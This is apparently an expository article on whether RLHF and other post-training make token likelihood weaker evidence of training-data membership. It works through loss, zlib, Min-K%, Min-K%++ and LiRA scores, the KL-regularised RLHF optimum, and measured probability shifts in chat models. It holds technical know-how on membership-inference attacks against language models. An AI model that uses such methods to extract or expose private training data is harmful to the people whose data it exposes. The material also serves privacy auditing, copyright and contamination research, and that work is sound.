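# Does RLHF make token likelihood a weaker sign that a text was in the training data?

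## How token probabilities reveal training data, and what happens to a model after pretraining

Membership inference is the task of deciding, from a model's behaviour, whether a particular item was in its training data. For a language model, the item is usually a text, such as a news article, a chapter of a novel or an exam question. Texts that were in the training data are called members, and all others are called non-members. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, trace the idea to genomics, where researchers showed that published statistics could reveal whether a given genome was in the underlying database.

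Most tests for whether a text was in a language model's training data rely on the model's tendency to give higher probability to text it trained on. But people rarely use a model straight out of pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns from web pages, books and code. Developers train this base model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the model for answers that people are likely to prefer. This extra training changes the probabilities that the tests use. Whether it also makes those probabilities weaker evidence depends on what the tests measure and what each kind of training does.

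### Why training leaves a trace

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur gives the probability of the whole text:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ stands for everything before token $t$. The product shrinks fast as texts get longer, so researchers take logarithms and average:

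$$s_{\text{loss}}(x)=\frac{\log p(x_1)+\log p(x_2\mid x_1)+\dots+\log p(x_T\mid x_{<T})}{T}$$

This is the log-likelihood of the text. The loss is the same number with its sign reversed, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. *PDR* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines its scores so that a higher value always points towards membership, and the formulas below follow the same convention.

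Pretraining minimises the loss over a huge corpus. For each batch of texts, the training program computes how the loss would change with each weight in the network, then moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it. If the batch held a single text and the step were small enough, that text's log-likelihood would be sure to rise. The log-likelihood of similar texts would rise too, since a step on one football report makes other football reports more probable. Membership inference relies on the part of the rise that other texts do not share. The membership gap measures this part as the difference in average log-likelihood between members and comparable non-members.

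In large models this gap is small. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, point out that models trained on massive corpora have nearly the same loss on training text as on fresh text, although a perfect solution to the training problem would memorise what follows every prefix in the corpus. GPT-2, an OpenAI model, had a training loss only about 10% below its test loss, even after about 12 passes through its data. Pretraining today often uses each text only once. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, cite theoretical bounds under which a text leaves a stronger trace if it occurs more often or the learning rate (the size of each training update) is higher, and a weaker trace if the dataset is larger.

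### The scores

The simplest test is to pick a threshold for $s_{\text{loss}}$ and call every text above it a member. But some texts are easy for any model to predict. Carlini, Tramèr and their co-authors drew 200,000 samples from GPT-2 and searched the most probable ones for memorised passages, but many were one phrase repeated over and over. GPT-2 also assigned high probability to counting from 1 to 100, which is poor evidence that any particular document was in its training data.

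One of their remedies was to compare the model's score with the work of an ordinary compression program, zlib, which has no training data at all. If $\text{zlib}(x)$ is the size of the compressed text in bits, then

$$s_{\text{zlib}}(x)=\frac{s_{\text{loss}}(x)}{\text{zlib}(x)}$$

A repeated phrase compresses to almost nothing, so dividing its negative log-likelihood by its compressed size pushes its score back down. Among samples that began from snippets of web text, Carlini and colleagues confirmed that 67 of the 100 candidates picked with this zlib correction were memorised, compared with 39 of the 100 picked by perplexity alone.

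Min-K% discards the easy tokens instead. Shi and colleagues reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives very low probability, and that a text from the training data contains fewer of them. They keep only the $k$% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, the set $S_k(x)$, and average over those:

$$s_{\text{Min-K\%}}(x)=\frac{1}{|S_k(x)|}\sum_{t\in S_k(x)}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

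After trying values between 10 and 50, they settled on $k=20$.

To illustrate the difference, suppose that each word in "The ferry left Oban at dawn" is one token. The probabilities are invented. One pair of columns is for a model that never trained on the sentence, and the other is for the same model after training on it. The example uses the lowest third, or two tokens, because 20% of six tokens is barely more than one.

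| Token | Probability before | Log | Probability after | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| ferry | 0.002 | −6.21 | 0.004 | −5.52 |
| left | 0.08 | −2.53 | 0.08 | −2.53 |
| Oban | 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| at | 0.30 | −1.20 | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| dawn | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| Loss score (all six) | | −3.69 | | −3.19 |
| Min-K% score (lowest two) | | −6.56 | | −5.06 |

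Training raised the loss score by 0.50 and the Min-K% score by 1.50. The total rise, about three units of log-probability, is the same in both cases, but Min-K% spreads it over two tokens where the loss score spreads it over six. That only worked because the rise fell on the improbable words. Had training made "left" and "at" more probable and touched nothing else, Min-K% would not have moved. (After one pass through a web-scale corpus, nobody should expect a typical rise anywhere near this large.)

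Min-K% still has the old problem with easy text. As *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes, it tends to mistake an unseen text made of common words for a member. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, try to correct for difficulty at each token. They replace the log-probability with

$$z_t=\frac{\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

and then average the lowest $k$% of these values as before. Here $\mu_t$ is the mean log-probability over the whole vocabulary at that position, weighted by the model's own probabilities, and $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the vocabulary has ten words and the actual next word has probability 0.2. If the other nine share the rest equally, the actual word is the model's top choice and $z_t$ is 2.0. If one rival has 0.7 and the remaining eight share 0.1, $z_t$ is about −0.5. Min-K% cannot tell these cases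 apart. The rationale is that training by maximum likelihood tends to turn training examples into local peaks of the learned distribution. Zhang and co-authors derive this for continuous data and carry it over to tokens by analogy, so it is a motivation and hardly a guarantee. The score also needs the full distribution over the vocabulary, which closed models such as GPT-3 do not supply.

All these averages weight early and late tokens equally. Liu and colleagues found that in LLaMA-13B, a model from Meta, the gap between members and non-members is widest at the start of a text and narrows as context builds up. Context makes the next word easier to predict whether or not the text was in the corpus. Their method therefore gives early tokens more weight.

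A more direct approach is to find out how probable the text would have been without the training. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, built the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, on this idea. The attacker trains many reference models on random subsets of similar data, so that some include the text $x$ and some do not. Each reference model yields a loss on $x$. The attacker fits one bell curve to the losses from models that trained on $x$ and another to the losses from models that did not, then checks which curve better accounts for the target model's loss $f_\theta(x)$:

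$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{p_{\text{IN}}(f_\theta(x))}{p_{\text{OUT}}(f_\theta(x))}$$

A ratio above 1 is evidence that the text was in the training data. Predictable text doesn't score higher just for being predictable, because the reference models also assign it a high probability. However, the method needs reference models, and for a large language model, obtaining even one may be infeasible. An alternative that takes less compute is to compare the target with a single smaller model.

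LiRA also depends on the membership gap. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that, for classifiers, LiRA's success is strongly related to the ratio of test loss to training loss. If the same holds for language models, later training that narrows the gap would weaken LiRA as well as the attacks that need less compute.

### What a score can prove

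Researchers usually summarise a score by its AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. On WikiMIA, a test set of Wikipedia articles, Shi and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.72 for Min-K% and 0.67 for the plain loss score. The members are older articles and the non-members describe later events, so part of the difference between their scores may come from the dates rather than training.

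The newer methods look weaker in better-matched tests. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2, whose training data is fully public. They matched members and non-members closely on vocabulary, and on date and quality where they could. Zlib, one of the oldest scores, averaged 0.68, the best of 15 methods that need no labelled examples. Min-K% reached 0.66, and Min-K%++ only 0.56. Shi, Xiang and colleagues suspect that the token-by-token correction in Min-K%++ removes part of the signal.

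Putting much more compute into the attack does not help much either. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models to run LiRA properly. Its AUC never reached 0.7 on models that made one pass over a typical amount of data. The attack did better when data was repeated, with an AUC of 0.744 on a small model that made two passes over half the data, compared with 0.620 on one that made a single pass over all of it.

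An AUC of 0.6 is weak evidence that any single text was in the training data. Suppose the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width. An AUC of 0.6 then puts the two centres about a third of a standard deviation apart. If the threshold is strict enough that only 1% of non-members pass it, about 2.5% of members pass. If a publisher tests 10,000 articles, of which 1,000 were in the corpus, the test flags about 25 of those and 90 of the others, so nearly four in five flagged articles were not in the corpus. *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) describes the same problem in attacks on image classifiers, where false positives far outnumber true positives because most candidates in practice are non-members.

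The bell curves are a generous assumption. In an image classifier that Carlini and colleagues trained for their work on LiRA, predicting membership from the loss was right 60% of the time on a balanced set. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its membership predictions should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. Its successes came from high-loss images, which it correctly identified as non-members. When only 0.1% of non-members could be wrongly flagged, it identified no members. This measure, the true positive rate (TPR) at a low false positive rate (FPR), is the share of members identified when only a small, fixed share of non-members is wrongly flagged. Carlini and colleagues recommend it over AUC because AUC can understate an attack's threat as well as overstate it. An attack that identifies one member in a thousand with certainty and guesses about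 the rest has an AUC barely above 0.5, yet it completely breaches the privacy of those few people.

Even if a test has a respectable true positive rate, a claimant also needs its false positive rate, which is how often the test would flag the disputed text in a model that never trained on it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that nobody outside the company can establish this rate for a production model. An outsider would have to retrain the model many times without the text, but the training data is secret and the cost prohibitive. Testing on other texts known to be non-members does not solve this, since those texts may differ from the disputed one in many ways.

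The objection is strong, but it applies only to text that its owner did not prepare in advance. A publisher can add a random nine-digit number to each article before posting it. If the model later ranks the true number among its $k$ most probable out of $N$ possible numbers, the probability of that happening by chance is at most $k/N$, and the test requires no retraining. For unmarked text already on the web, a likelihood score is at best a reason to investigate further.

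### From base model to chat model

"RLHF" often serves as a loose name for everything that happens after pretraining. That is unfortunate here, because the stages treat text quite differently.

| Stage | What it trains on | Does it directly raise the likelihood of a fixed text? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, books, code | Yes |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Example responses to prompts | Yes, the responses |
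| Reward model | Human comparisons of responses | No |
| RLHF with PPO | Prompts and the model's own answers | Not by itself |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Pairs of preferred and rejected responses | Only relative to the rejected one |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) | Prompts with checkable answers, and the model's own attempts | No |

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the classic recipe, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. It starts with SFT on demonstrations from paid labelers. The objective is again next-token prediction, and in the form given in *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), only the response tokens count towards the loss. SFT therefore raises the likelihood of a demonstrated response directly, as pretraining does for an article, and may raise it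 more. OpenAI's SFT models overfit on validation loss after one pass through the demonstrations, but further passes still improved human ratings. As a model overfits in this way, a membership gap opens between the demonstrations and similar responses that were not in the training data.

People then compare responses, and the developers train a reward model to predict their choices. *OpenRLHF* (2024) explains that this model starts as a copy of the SFT model with the final layer removed, and outputs a single number for a prompt and response. Training on the compared texts changes the reward model's weights, but those texts affect the chat model only through the scores it later receives.

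In the reinforcement learning step, the chat model generates its own answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm PPO makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. A KL penalty at each token discourages the model from moving far from the SFT model. Because this step has no target text, a newspaper article from the pretraining corpus becomes more or less probable only as a side effect of changes to the answers.

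InstructGPT was an exception to this because OpenAI's standard version mixed ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning, a variant called PPO-ptx. Those updates directly raised the likelihood of some of the old web text, whatever effect PPO had on it. Predicting how RLHF affects membership tests therefore requires knowing whether the developer mixed in pretraining updates.

DPO skips the reward model, and *InstructionCP* (2024) lists it among the methods that optimise for human preferences without necessarily learning a reward function. It trains on fixed pairs of written responses, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The two can both become less probable, provided that the rejected one falls further. RLVR returns to the loop of prompt, answer and grade, but replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the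 final number is correct. A common algorithm for this is GRPO, a relative of PPO that grades each answer against others to the same prompt. The model learns from its own attempts, so it never has to reproduce a worked solution printed in the dataset.

After a "mid-training" phase on selected high-quality text, OLMo 2 went through SFT, DPO and RLVR. Comparing a base model with its chat version captures the combined effect of every training stage between them, so a difference does not by itself show that reinforcement learning caused it.

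Post-training makes likelihood a weaker sign of membership only if it shrinks the gap between the scores of members and non-members or increases the scatter within each group. If it lowered the log-likelihood of every text by the same amount, the AUC would not change, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. However, a threshold chosen on the base model would then miss most members.

### Three different questions about a chat model

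Copyright owners mostly want to know whether a text was in the pretraining data when they can examine only the chat model. This is the issue behind several lawsuits over training data, including *New York Times v. OpenAI*, and resolving it requires a test that very rarely misidentifies a particular work as training data. Hayes and colleagues found that texts from late in pretraining tend to be easier to detect than texts from early on, which suggests that any long stretch of further training would make pretraining texts somewhat harder to detect, with or without human feedback.

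Whether a text was in the post-training data is a separate question that matters especially to privacy auditors. The SFT data for OLMo 2, for example, includes WildChat, a collection of conversations between real users and a chatbot. Post-training is the most recent training the model has had, but whether it should show up in a text's likelihood depends on which stage used the text. Auditors also need to test whether attempts to remove text from a model have worked. Shi and colleagues used Min-K% to examine a model that its developers had trained to forget copyrighted books, and found that it could still produce related content.

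Benchmark makers have to worry about both kinds of data, because a test question that leaks into training at any stage can inflate a model's results. Shi and colleagues document in *OLMo-Detect* that material from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, appears in both the mid-training and RLVR stages of OLMo 2. A high score on such a problem may show that the model trained on it, but it does not identify the stage.

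Some tests prompt the model and score its answers rather than the candidate text, for instance by checking whether repeated samples are nearly identical. Outsiders often have little choice but to use these tests, since a commercial service may return only text. The term "black-box" does not always mean text-only access. Shi, Ajith and co-authors use it for Min-K%, which needs token probabilities, while Zhang, Sun and co-authors use the more cautious term "grey-box" for such access.

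A text's likelihood can show that it was probably in the training data even when the model is very unlikely to generate it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked most strongly as members of the training data, and 713 of them were. They then tried to get the model to continue those 713 from their opening tokens. They estimated that even the easiest text would take more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Reinforcement learning further complicates the use of a model's answers as evidence, because it acts directly on them and can make them more uniform on a prompt whether or not the text in question was in the training data.

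## What theory predicts for the likelihood of a text

If reinforcement learning with a KL penalty reached its known optimum, a short formula would give the change in the log-probability of every response to every training prompt. Real training stops short of that optimum, and news articles and novels are not responses to prompts. Still, the formula shows which kinds of change would weaken a membership test and which would not affect it.

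### The objective and its optimum

Let $x$ be a prompt and $y$ a complete response to it. The model before reinforcement learning, usually the SFT model, gives the response a probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, and the reward model gives it a score $r(x,y)$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, write the RLHF objective as a search for the model $\pi$ that maximises

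$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's own responses to the training prompts $D$. The KL divergence is the average of $\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ over those same responses, and it is zero when the two models agree. $\beta$ sets how much reward the model must gain to justify a given divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that with no penalty, the best model puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward.

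The objective splits into a separate problem for each prompt, which *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses to prove that the solution is unique. So fix one prompt. The probabilities of all responses must sum to 1, and a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ enforces this. Differentiating with respect to the probability of a single response gives the condition derived in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026):

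$$r(x,y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

The new probability is the old one times a factor that grows with the reward, rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. Statistical physicists call this form the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces how it reached RLHF through control theory. Korbak and his co-authors interpret it as a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

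Taking logarithms gives the shift in each response's log-probability:

$$\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)=\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x)$$

Here is a made-up prompt with three possible responses and $\beta=1$, so that $Z=3.46$ and $\log Z=1.24$.

| Response | Old probability | Reward | New probability | Shift in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 2 | 0.53 | +0.76 |
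| B | 0.50 | 1 | 0.39 | −0.24 |
| C | 0.25 | 0 | 0.07 | −1.24 |

Response B has exactly the average reward and still becomes less probable. This would happen to any response with average reward whenever rewards differ, because $\log Z(x)$ is then larger than the average of $r/\beta$ under the old model, by Jensen's inequality. A response's reward must therefore exceed the average by some margin for its probability to stay the same. Adding 10 to all three rewards would leave the probabilities unchanged, because the added constant cancels when dividing by $Z(x)$.

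At the ideal optimum, the new log-probability is the old one plus $r/\beta-\log Z$, so it still contains any trace that pretraining left. Dividing the new probability by the old one removes that trace and keeps only the shift. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to look for preference data, but at the ideal optimum it would be the wrong score for finding pretraining data.

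### From the shift to the AUC

Membership scores are averages over tokens, so a response of $T$ tokens has its score shifted by

$$\delta=\frac{r(x,y)/\beta-\log Z(x)}{T}$$

The new membership gap is the old gap plus the difference between the average $\delta$ of members and the average $\delta$ of non-members. The scatter within each group changes as well, unless $\delta$ is the same for every text. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the AUC depends only on the ratio of gap to scatter:

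$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{gap}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Suppose that members average −2.30 before RLHF, non-members average −2.40, and the standard deviation is 0.40.

| What RLHF does to the scores | Gap | Standard deviation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.570 |
| Lowers every text by the same amount | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.570 |
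| Adds independent noise with standard deviation 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.556 |
| Halves the gap | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.535 |
| Widens the gap by half | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.605 |

Noise is a rather inefficient way to hide membership. Noise three-quarters as large as the original scatter lowers AUC by 0.014, while halving the gap lowers it by 0.035. To match that larger drop, the noise would need a standard deviation of 0.69, well above the original scatter. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.013, so a single test of the chat model could easily miss the effect of the noise.

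Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, came across a nearly perfect case of a shared shift. They trained Qwen2-7B, an Alibaba model, with GRPO on 640 mathematics prompts. Of these, 64 came from the benchmark MATH-500 and served as members, and another 64 problems from the benchmark stayed out of training. The reward depended on the final answer, with a small bonus for putting it in a box, and never on the written reference solution. The loss on the members' reference solutions nevertheless rose by 0.24 after 10 steps and by 0.56 after 20. It rose equally for the held-out problems, to within 0.01, and the AUC of the loss score stayed at 0.49. (Supervised training on the same problems took it to 0.66 after one pass and 0.91 after two.)

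The AUC in that experiment was already 0.49 before the reinforcement learning, so there was no gap to remove. The result shows that a large shift need not create a gap, but not whether a large shift would remove an existing one. After a shared shift, an auditor who keeps the old threshold can catch far fewer members. In the worked example, a threshold that only 1% of non-members pass would catch about one member in 53. If every score then fell by 0.56 and the auditor kept that threshold, it would catch about one in 4,000.

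The amount of noise per token depends on $\beta$ and on the length of the text. If $r/\beta-\log Z$ varies between texts with a standard deviation of 10, as it might if $\beta$ were 0.1 and rewards typically differed by about 1, it adds noise of 0.05 per token to a 200-token text, and the AUC stays at 0.570. For a 20-token text it adds 0.50 per token, and the AUC drops to 0.544 if the original gap and scatter are the same. Short responses are affected more because the reward is a single number for the whole response.

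Extra variation does not always make detection harder, either. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, prove this for a different adjustment, which subtracts from the loss a multiple of the model's predictive entropy (its uncertainty about the next token). If members and non-members have the same average entropy, the average gap between them stays the same. If differences in loss and in entropy also tend to go together, a suitably small multiple reduces the scatter around that gap. A shift from RLHF could have the same effect if it lowered the likelihood of the easiest texts most. If the noise in the table has a correlation of −0.5 with the original scores within each group, the standard deviation falls to 0.36 and the AUC rises to 0.578.

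### When the shift depends on membership

A shift in likelihood matters most if it differs between members and non-members. The reward is a function of the text, so a polite and accurate answer gets a high score whether or not the pretraining corpus contained it. If an auditor has matched the two groups well, their average rewards should be about equal, and $r/\beta$ gives no obvious reason for the likelihood gap between them to change. However, the reward model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model, so its scores may depend partly on whether a text was in the pretraining corpus. The derivation doesn't determine the size or direction of that effect.

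RLHF can also change the difference in log-probability through the normaliser $Z(x)$, which matters for responses that the model has memorised heavily. For example, suppose one version of a reference model trained on a particular response and gives it probability 0.5, while another version did not and gives it 0.1. All other responses have reward 0, and $\beta$ is 1. Before RLHF, the difference in log-probability is 1.61.

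| Reward of the response | Probability if trained on it | Probability if not | Difference in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.61 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.015 | 2.09 |

Rewarding the response shrinks the gap, because a probability of 0.5 can at most double, while penalising it widens the gap. So even in this simple setting, where the reward doesn't depend on membership, the same objective can push the gap either way. The effect shrinks for long texts, because a response with a very small probability contributes almost nothing to $Z(x)$.

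The prediction is different for membership in the alignment data. A reward model that overfits will score a preferred response from its own training set above an equally good one that it never trained on. RLHF then passes some of this difference on to the chat model, which widens the gap between the two responses' likelihoods. Feng and colleagues' intuition is that PPO should leak less about the preference data than DPO, because DPO trains the final model directly on that data and PPO does not.

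### Ordinary documents and imperfect training

Rafailov and colleagues derive the optimum for prompts in the RLHF training set, assuming the model can assign any probabilities. Such a model would act like a lookup table with a separate row of probabilities for each possible context, and RLHF would change only the rows for its own prompts. A newspaper article scored from its first word, with no user prompt before it, would therefore keep exactly the same log-likelihood.

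A neural network is not a lookup table, because the same weights produce the probabilities in every context. If training moves the weights by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, the log-likelihood of a document $d$ changes by roughly

$$\Delta\log p(d)\approx\nabla_\theta\log p(d)\cdot\Delta\theta$$

As in pretraining, an update that favours one text can also raise the likelihood of similar texts if they pull the weights in similar directions. This changes the membership gap only if the overlap differs, on average, between documents that were in the corpus and comparable ones that were not. In a network with billions of weights, a small step in an arbitrary direction would barely change the gap, but RLHF takes many steps, and their directions are not arbitrary. The approximation also breaks down as the changes accumulate, so it cannot rule out the gradual fading that Hayes and colleagues observed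 for texts from early in pretraining.

The KL penalty keeps the chat model close to the old one, but this gives the trace only limited protection. The penalty is an average over the responses that the chat model produces to the training prompts. If the probability of one response falls from one in a million to one in a billion, its log-probability drops by 6.9, but the KL divergence barely changes. The average does not include documents outside the chat format.

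Even for the training prompts, the optimum is only a target:

- PPO receives no reward signal for a response that the model practically never generates, so the shift there depends on how the network generalises from other responses.
- GRPO can include the same kind of penalty, as in the version that Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026), in *WildTrace*, set out, but it also rescales rewards within each group of responses and clips its updates.
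- DPO aims at the same optimum, but $\log Z(x)$ cancels out of its loss, which therefore stays the same if both responses lose the same amount of log-probability.

Developers also rarely train until the objective stops improving. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping once the model has moved a chosen distance. A published value of $\beta$ is therefore a poor guide to how far a particular text's likelihood has shifted. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the network may also be unable to represent the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when this happens and $\beta$ is small, training tends to concentrate the model's probability on ever fewer valid responses.

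### Why sharpening affects the scores differently

This kind of concentration, or sharpening, can change the ranking of texts in ways that depend on the score. A simple way to produce it is to use the old model's log-probability as the reward. Substituting $r=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ into the optimum raises every probability to the power $1+1/\beta$, which is 2 when $\beta=1$, and then rescales the results to sum to one.

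This example uses a vocabulary of three words and two texts, each one word long. In both texts, the actual word is the one to which the model assigns the highest probability.

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities before | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.65, 0.175, 0.175 |
| Probabilities after | 0.783, 0.196, 0.022 | 0.873, 0.063, 0.063 |
| Log-probability of the actual word, before | −0.51 | −0.43 |
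| Log-probability of the actual word, after | −0.25 | −0.14 |
| Min-K%++ before | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Min-K%++ after | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Sharpening makes both words more probable, so the loss score of each text rises. Both Min-K%++ scores fall, because sharpening also changes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ in the Min-K%++ formula. For text A, $\mu$ rises from −0.90 to −0.59, more than the log-probability of the actual word rises, and $\sigma$ grows from 0.56 to 0.73. The two Min-K%++ scores fall by different amounts, which reverses their order. If B is a member and A is not, the loss score ranks them correctly before and after sharpening, but Min-K%++ ranks them correctly only before.

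The loss score can also reverse its ranking while Min-K%++ keeps the same one. Suppose the candidate words have probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 in text A and 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26 in text B, and the first word is again the actual one. Squaring and renormalizing turns 0.50 into 0.51 and 0.48 into 0.63, because A's word has a close rival and B's does not. The loss score ranks A higher before the change and B higher after it, while Min-K%++ ranks B higher both times, so neither score is more robust in general.

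Plain Min-K% is sensitive to sharpening because it averages only a text's least probable words, whose log-probabilities change the most. In the first version of text A, squaring raises the log-probability of the most likely word by 0.27 but lowers that of the least likely by 1.53. Whether this helps or hurts detection depends on whether sharpening increases the gap between the average scores of training texts and other texts by a larger factor than the spread of scores within each group.

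Sharper predictions could matter more for Min-K%++, because so much of its performance comes from $\mu$ and $\sigma$. When Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested LLaMA-13B on WikiMIA, log-probabilities alone gave an AUC of 0.68, and correcting for $\mu$ and $\sigma$ raised it to 0.85. The dates of the articles may account for some of that improvement. Still, a chat model with sharper predictions differs from the models on which they tuned the method.

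RLHF does not have to sharpen the distribution, though. If the old model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and $r/\beta$ is 2.2 higher for the rarer one, the optimum is an even split. In theory, then, RLHF can weaken likelihood as a sign of membership, but it does not have to. The outcome depends on how the shifts in a real model's likelihoods relate to membership, which the objective does not determine.

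## How far post-training moves next-token probabilities

Post-training makes a model much more certain of its own answers, although the base model would also have chosen most of the words in those answers. Chat models are worse than their base models at predicting the next word in ordinary documents. This drop matters most for membership inference, which scores text the model didn't write, but few researchers have measured it.

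### Most words in an answer keep their rank

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared Llama-2-7b with its chat version on 1,000 user prompts. The chat model wrote each answer by taking its most probable token at every step. Given the same prompt and partial answer, the base model ranked the chat model's next token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. In two other pairs, fewer than one token in twelve fell outside the base model's top three. The chat models in those pairs, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, had gone through SFT but not RLHF, so the pattern is not specific to RLHF.

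The tokens whose probabilities shifted were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", while those for names and facts usually did not shift. The base and chat models differed most at the start of an answer and agreed increasingly as it continued. Part of that agreement comes from the method, because the base model is continuing an answer already written in the chat model's style, with an opening like "Thank you for asking! The". *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes the same pattern in small summarization models. After SFT, PPO or DPO, most tokens were still the pretrained model's first choice, and the changes came mainly at the beginning and the end.

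Reinforcement learning without any SFT can change even fewer predictions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions that went through RLVR. It measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the base model's predictions and each version's at every position, which is 0 if the predictions are identical and 0.69 if they have nothing in common. On the RLVR models' own answers to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for one version and more than 83% for the other, which used a less restrictive variant of GRPO with no KL penalty. SFT on the same base model changed predictions at many more positions. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports that where GRPO does change a prediction markedly, it mostly reweights candidates that the base model already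 favoured.

These percentages overstate how stable the predictions are for a membership test. The Qwen team found that the unchanged positions were mostly those where the model was already confident, such as a digit or bracket that had to come next. Min-K% ignores such tokens. A few large changes can also move an average. If 2% of a text's tokens each lose 5 units of log-probability, the loss score falls by 0.10, equal to the whole membership gap in the earlier worked example.

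### The same ranking with different probabilities

A token can keep its rank while its probability changes a great deal. Suppose that only three words could come next, with these invented probabilities:

| Word | Base model | Chat model | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.45 | 0.95 | +0.75 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.03 | −2.30 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.02 | −2.53 |

Both models rank the same word first, so Lin and colleagues' measure shows no change. But the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.17, above the 0.1 cutoff for a large change in *Sparse but Critical*. If a document contains the second candidate word instead, that word's log-probability drops by 2.30.

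Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this change with the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token and roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. In the example, it falls from 2.9 to 1.3. They sampled answers from base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on tasks that included news writing, stories and exam questions. The branching factor was typically two to five times lower in the chat models than in the base models, and at the start of an answer it could be 1.2 instead of 12.

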